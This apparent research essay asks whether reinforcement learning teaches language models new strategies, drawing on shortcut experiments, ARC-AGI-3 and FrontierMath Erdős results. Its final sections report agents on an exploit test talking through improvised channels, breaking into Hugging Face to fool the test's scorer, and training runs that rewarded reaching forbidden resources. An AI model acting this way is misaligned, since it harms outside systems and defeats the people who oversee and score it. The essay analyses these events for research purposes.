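Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a false shortcut appears in 1 of the 4 successes and 6 of the 12 failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate all 4 successes, including the one with the shortcut.

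Valid shortcuts became common only if pretraining had included runs of several reductions in a row. When the researchers kept the number of reductions the same but scattered them, the model behaved much like one that had seen far fewer reductions. Knowing the individual rules was not enough to make valid shortcuts common, just as separate skills were not enough in *Select and Improve*.

These experiments give some support to the objection that short training understates what reinforcement learning can add. In the rewriting task, shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and became more common than ordinary steps only at about 12,500. Sun and colleagues would have reported a failure if they had stopped 400 steps after switching rewards.

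*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller effect of this kind. Early training mostly taught a model to format its answers properly, but after an apparent plateau, 2,000 more steps raised its accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. Longer training does not always help, however, as the losses of the ProRL models show.

### Familiar steps and new kinds of strategy

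A model can start solving problems it used to fail without learning any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes this to the way errors compound over long chains of reasoning. If a solution takes thirty steps and the model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, it completes the solution about once in 44,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is about 2 per cent, so most tests would count the problem as unsolvable. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 98 per cent, the model succeeds more than half the time. This improvement could be called either sharpening or a new ability.

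The shortcuts in the rewriting task come a little closer to being new strategies, since each one is a new step built from old ones. But Abdulsalam and colleagues made problems hard by limiting how much the model could write. The pretrained model might have solved many of them with a higher limit, so its failures do not show that it lacked the necessary strategies. The training taught it a more compact way to apply rules it could already use.

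They then tested Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits, again with a limit on length. After fine-tuning on one-gate simplifications, the model solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each.

One of the model's shortcuts simplified "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to "X", because the part in brackets is always false. The model applied it correctly in seven of nine test circuits, although no demonstration had included it and no training problem had required it. The shortcut extended a familiar idea, since the model had learned related ones that also removed a part with a constant value. The model might also have used this shortcut during training and been rewarded for it, even though no problem required it.

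*OMEGA* distinguishes three kinds of generalization: applying a known skill to a harder problem (exploratory), combining skills learned separately (compositional), and finding a different approach when the familiar one no longer works (transformative). Exploratory generalization roughly corresponds to a new size in Sokoban, and transformative generalization to a new kind of strategy. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on transformative problems stayed near zero in most settings, even when the model had improved greatly on its training problems.

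Sun and colleagues used the same three categories for programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Trained models improved on harder versions and on some combinations, such as a rotating ball in a rotating box, but still did poorly on transformative problems. One of these used starting conditions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. A program that simulates every collision correctly should handle this case too, so the test may measure numerical accuracy as well as the ability to find a new approach.

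Yue and colleagues were right that reinforcement learning on familiar benchmarks mostly makes a model's existing solutions more reliable. Wu and colleagues found the same with longer training and many more attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. But Sun and colleagues and Abdulsalam and colleagues both trained models to solve problems that the starting models had failed in all of their many attempts, so the broader claim that training can never take a model beyond its base model no longer holds in practice.

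Where the researchers could trace the origin of these new abilities, it lay in combining, compressing or perfecting steps the model had already learned. The evidence for entirely new kinds of strategy is much weaker, and models mostly failed the direct tests. This matches the earlier example in which the search never proposed the door, although pretraining gives a language model far more options to propose.

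All these models are fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and most were trained on a narrow range of tasks. Larger models that train for longer on more varied problems may combine skills in ways that these experiments could not detect. It would also be harder to show that such a model's strategy was new, because nobody could check everything it had learned in pretraining.

### Planning inside the model

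Written reasoning shows some of a language model's planning, but a model can also plan without writing anything down. In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found that the model often represents possible rhyming words before it writes the next line of a poem. When the researchers suppressed one of these words or inserted another, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to a different ending. The represented word was therefore a plan that affected what the model wrote, like the plans in the Sokoban network.

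The study does not show that reinforcement learning produced this planning, because it did not compare the finished model with the same model before reinforcement learning. Pretraining alone could plausibly have produced it. Poets choose words early in a line to prepare for the rhyme at the end, so a model that anticipates the rhyme can predict those words better. Leela's look-ahead also came from training to predict the results of planning done outside the network, in that case by a tree search.

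Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning have so far provided more evidence about other internal changes than about changes in planning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studied how models internally represent errors in arithmetic. It concluded that training improved behaviour by changing which outputs the models favoured, and left those representations largely unchanged. This fits the view that training mostly sharpens existing abilities, but how a model plans could change even if its representation of errors does not.

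Yuan and colleagues found a clearer change in what their model wrote. Before training on pairs of functions, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, often working out just one function. After training, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining failures came from getting an individual function wrong. The model had learned to follow the structure of the whole problem, at least in its written answers. A similar experiment could test for internal planning by looking for the later functions in the model's activations while it worked on the first, both before and after training. If editing those activations changed the later steps only in the trained model, reinforcement learning would have produced a plan that the model used.

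## Unexpected strategies observed in language-model agents

The newest commercial models were almost certainly trained on more varied tasks than the small models in those experiments, and they now work as agents. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to a game, a computer or a proof checker and returns the results, so the model can keep working for hours. In tests, such agents have succeeded in settings designed to be unfamiliar and, in one case, took a route that the evaluators had tried to rule out. But the developers do not publish the training data or the weights, so outsiders who see what an agent did cannot tell what it had already learned in training.

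A strategy goes beyond training only if it is unlike anything the model read in pretraining or was rewarded for in reinforcement learning, and if the agent worked it out rather than finding it by chance. Checking whether a similar strategy was rewarded requires searching the records of every training episode, which only the developer has. The developer would still have to decide how similar two strategies must be to count as the same.

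Unexpected behaviour therefore has at least four possible explanations. Rewards may have strengthened a general planner, which then produced a new strategy. The model may have learned the strategy in pretraining. Training may have rewarded similar behaviour. Or the agent may have found the strategy by trial and error during the task itself. These explanations can combine, since a planner needs knowledge to work with and can run experiments to get more of it.

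### Games with unknown rules

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of abstract turn-based games that come without instructions. An agent has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is, then plan a way to reach it. The score depends on whether the agent finishes and how few actions it needs. People can solve every game, but the best commercial model scored 0.50 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026, according to figures revised in April.

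By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, also gives the model a score of 99.9 per cent on the same games. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The higher one comes from the Provider Adapter, a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

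These features had already greatly improved the scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the standard harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of keeping the reasoning and condensing the history. Many reports of Astra's success compared its 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for Sol to 62.7 per cent for Astra.

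The gap between the harnesses resembles the gap between Sokoban networks with and without memory. An agent that loses its reasoning after every action has to reconstruct its plan from whatever it wrote down. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result on the standard harness. An agent may therefore score low on the standard harness because it keeps losing its plans rather than because it cannot form them.

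Some of Astra's plans are visible in its notes. It invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the actions it intended to take. In one game, it wrote that it would extend one mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. This is a plan in the ordinary sense, although it exists in text. An experimenter could test whether the plan controls the agent's behavior by changing a note and seeing whether the next actions change to match, which would be much easier than editing activations.

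With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. Astra had to experiment because nobody told it the rules, but blind trial and error is a poor explanation for these results, since it evidently learned a lot from each action.

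The games' designers restricted them to basic notions, so pretraining probably contributed general methods more than facts about the games. In a separate test, Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Route-finding programs are common in textbooks and public code. A model trained on enough of them can build a conventional planner outside its own network, so success in this test is weak evidence of planning inside the network.

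It is harder to judge whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI says Astra came from years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but that description does not settle whether it practised on games with unknown rules. Preparation can greatly affect scores. The Decoder reported that in an earlier test, the model Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's makers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize scored Astra on games outside the public set, which is stronger evidence against memorised solutions than against practice on the same type of puzzle.

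Astra's results are still strong evidence of a flexible transition model, because Astra could work out new rules within a single game, while the Sokoban network's transition model was fixed in its kernels. The results are weaker evidence of new kinds of strategy, because an agent that has learned the rules of an unfamiliar game can often win with familiar strategies. ARC Prize also cautions that the games, unlike much of the real world, have predictable mechanics and closed-ended goals.

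### Open problems in mathematics

Some mathematical problems had no complete solution when the models were trained. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model had 72 hours and a $300 budget to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

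In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more problems. It succeeded in all six attempts at one problem and all four at another, but in only one attempt out of three at two of the others. Another 172 attempts across 56 problems all failed. Astra may have been able to solve some of those problems, because it made only about three attempts at each, and a model that succeeds a third of the time will fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

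The number of solved problems has since grown. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI's page tracking the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. This counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, so the total is not a score under the fixed budget.

All the published training cutoffs for models that Epoch AI had tested by then were in June 2026 or earlier, before anyone had solved these problems. The models could not have copied the solutions, but they could have learned the techniques needed to build them. One example is Astra's proof concerning the Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture states that every graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every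 possible tree on k points, where k is no larger than n.

Suppose a graph has m edges. Astra's proof considers every ordering of the points and counts the edges at whichever point comes first. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, and each edge has two ends, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if some tree on k points is missing from the graph, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Therefore

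2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!,

which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges must contain the tree.

Induction and counting the same thing in two ways are standard techniques, but mathematicians had missed this particular count and the bound that makes it useful. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. The proof fits the pattern in the smaller experiments, where models combined steps they already knew, but at a far higher level of difficulty.

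Trial and error played a part. Astra's two successes within the budget took 15 and 16 hours, during which it could run programs and check parts of its proofs. Lean can reject a faulty step, but it does not show which quantity to count. On a first inspection, Astra's repeated solutions also appear to include three distinct arguments for each of two problems. This makes a single lucky guess unlikely and suggests the model could approach these problems in several ways.

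Training may well have included many smaller proofs in Lean, because automatic checking makes them easy to reward. That practice could have strengthened a general ability to plan proofs or a large collection of habits for particular kinds of proof, and the scores are consistent with either. Failures are also ambiguous, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines to formalise.

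### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had also meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

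METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reconstructed what happened in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), using about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

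Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the specified weakness could not be used to attack the program. OpenAI's technical report states that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for solutions. METR's reading better explains why agents that already believed their tasks were impossible would join in. It also implies a longer plan, in which the agents would break in to get information, use it to fool the scorer, and so pass the test.

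The agents had already found a shortcut to the data they needed, but they planned the attack at length because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the data. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

Their behaviour shows several signs of planning. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. But hundreds of the 700 participants switched to the attack only after one agent had found a way in and another had reproduced it, so they did not each invent it independently. Those who switched included over 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and warns that this may have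 made the group look more impressive and coordinated than it was.

OpenAI's disclosures best support the explanation that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a post through an interface that had no such function. The agent took control of parts of its computer that it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and earned a reward. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model.

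The communication between agents also had precedents. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels. In some cases, agents left notes as a memory aid or to test a system, and other agents found the notes and realised that they were not alone. Training then reinforced this communication. By July, the internal model was already familiar with sharing information this way, because it had trained while agents were using an earlier message board. The move from an official channel to improvised ones is a better candidate for a step beyond training than the attack is, and it happened before the test began.

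Pretraining could have supplied much of the rest, since accounts of computer attacks are widely available. OpenAI writes that the agents' conduct resembled coordinated attacks by people. But the agents also found previously unreported weaknesses, so they were not just following published instructions. They had many chances for trial and error because they shared results and built on one another's discoveries. OpenAI found that agents with more time to work were more likely to join the message board.

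The incident is a poor test of the earlier dispute between Gillen and mattmacdermott over whether a capable system would think of breaking into a server. They disagreed about a tactic that was missing from the training data, but training had rewarded these agents for going around obstacles by forbidden routes. What the agents did is therefore consistent even with mattmacdermott's more cautious view.

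### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

A developer could learn much more by running the same test on copies of one model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. The earliest copy would need some training in how to use the harness, or it might fail just because it got the format wrong. It would also need many attempts, for the same reason as in the pass@k comparisons. If it sometimes produced the strategy, pretraining would be enough to explain it, but if only the later copies did, the strategy would be a result of reinforcement learning.

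That result would not show whether rewards had strengthened a general planner or a more specific habit. To test this, the developer could replace the episodes that resemble the behaviour with other tasks that require planning, then repeat the training. For the attack, this would mean removing the rewards for probing and improvised communication. If the retrained agent still found similar routes in a sealed simulation, the case for a general planner would be much stronger. Limiting feedback during the test would show how much the agent depended on trial and error.

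In a test modelled on the incident, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. They are separate models, so the difference could come from any part of their training. The test also measures what the models tend to do, not which strategies they can produce. OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold without changing the weights.

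The Decoder reported that METR has called for investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs. METR's own inquiry into the attack did not cover how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI removed some details of the internal model's training from the published account. METR's investigators also could not run the model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident. OpenAI restricted access to the model's weights as well, even for its own researchers.
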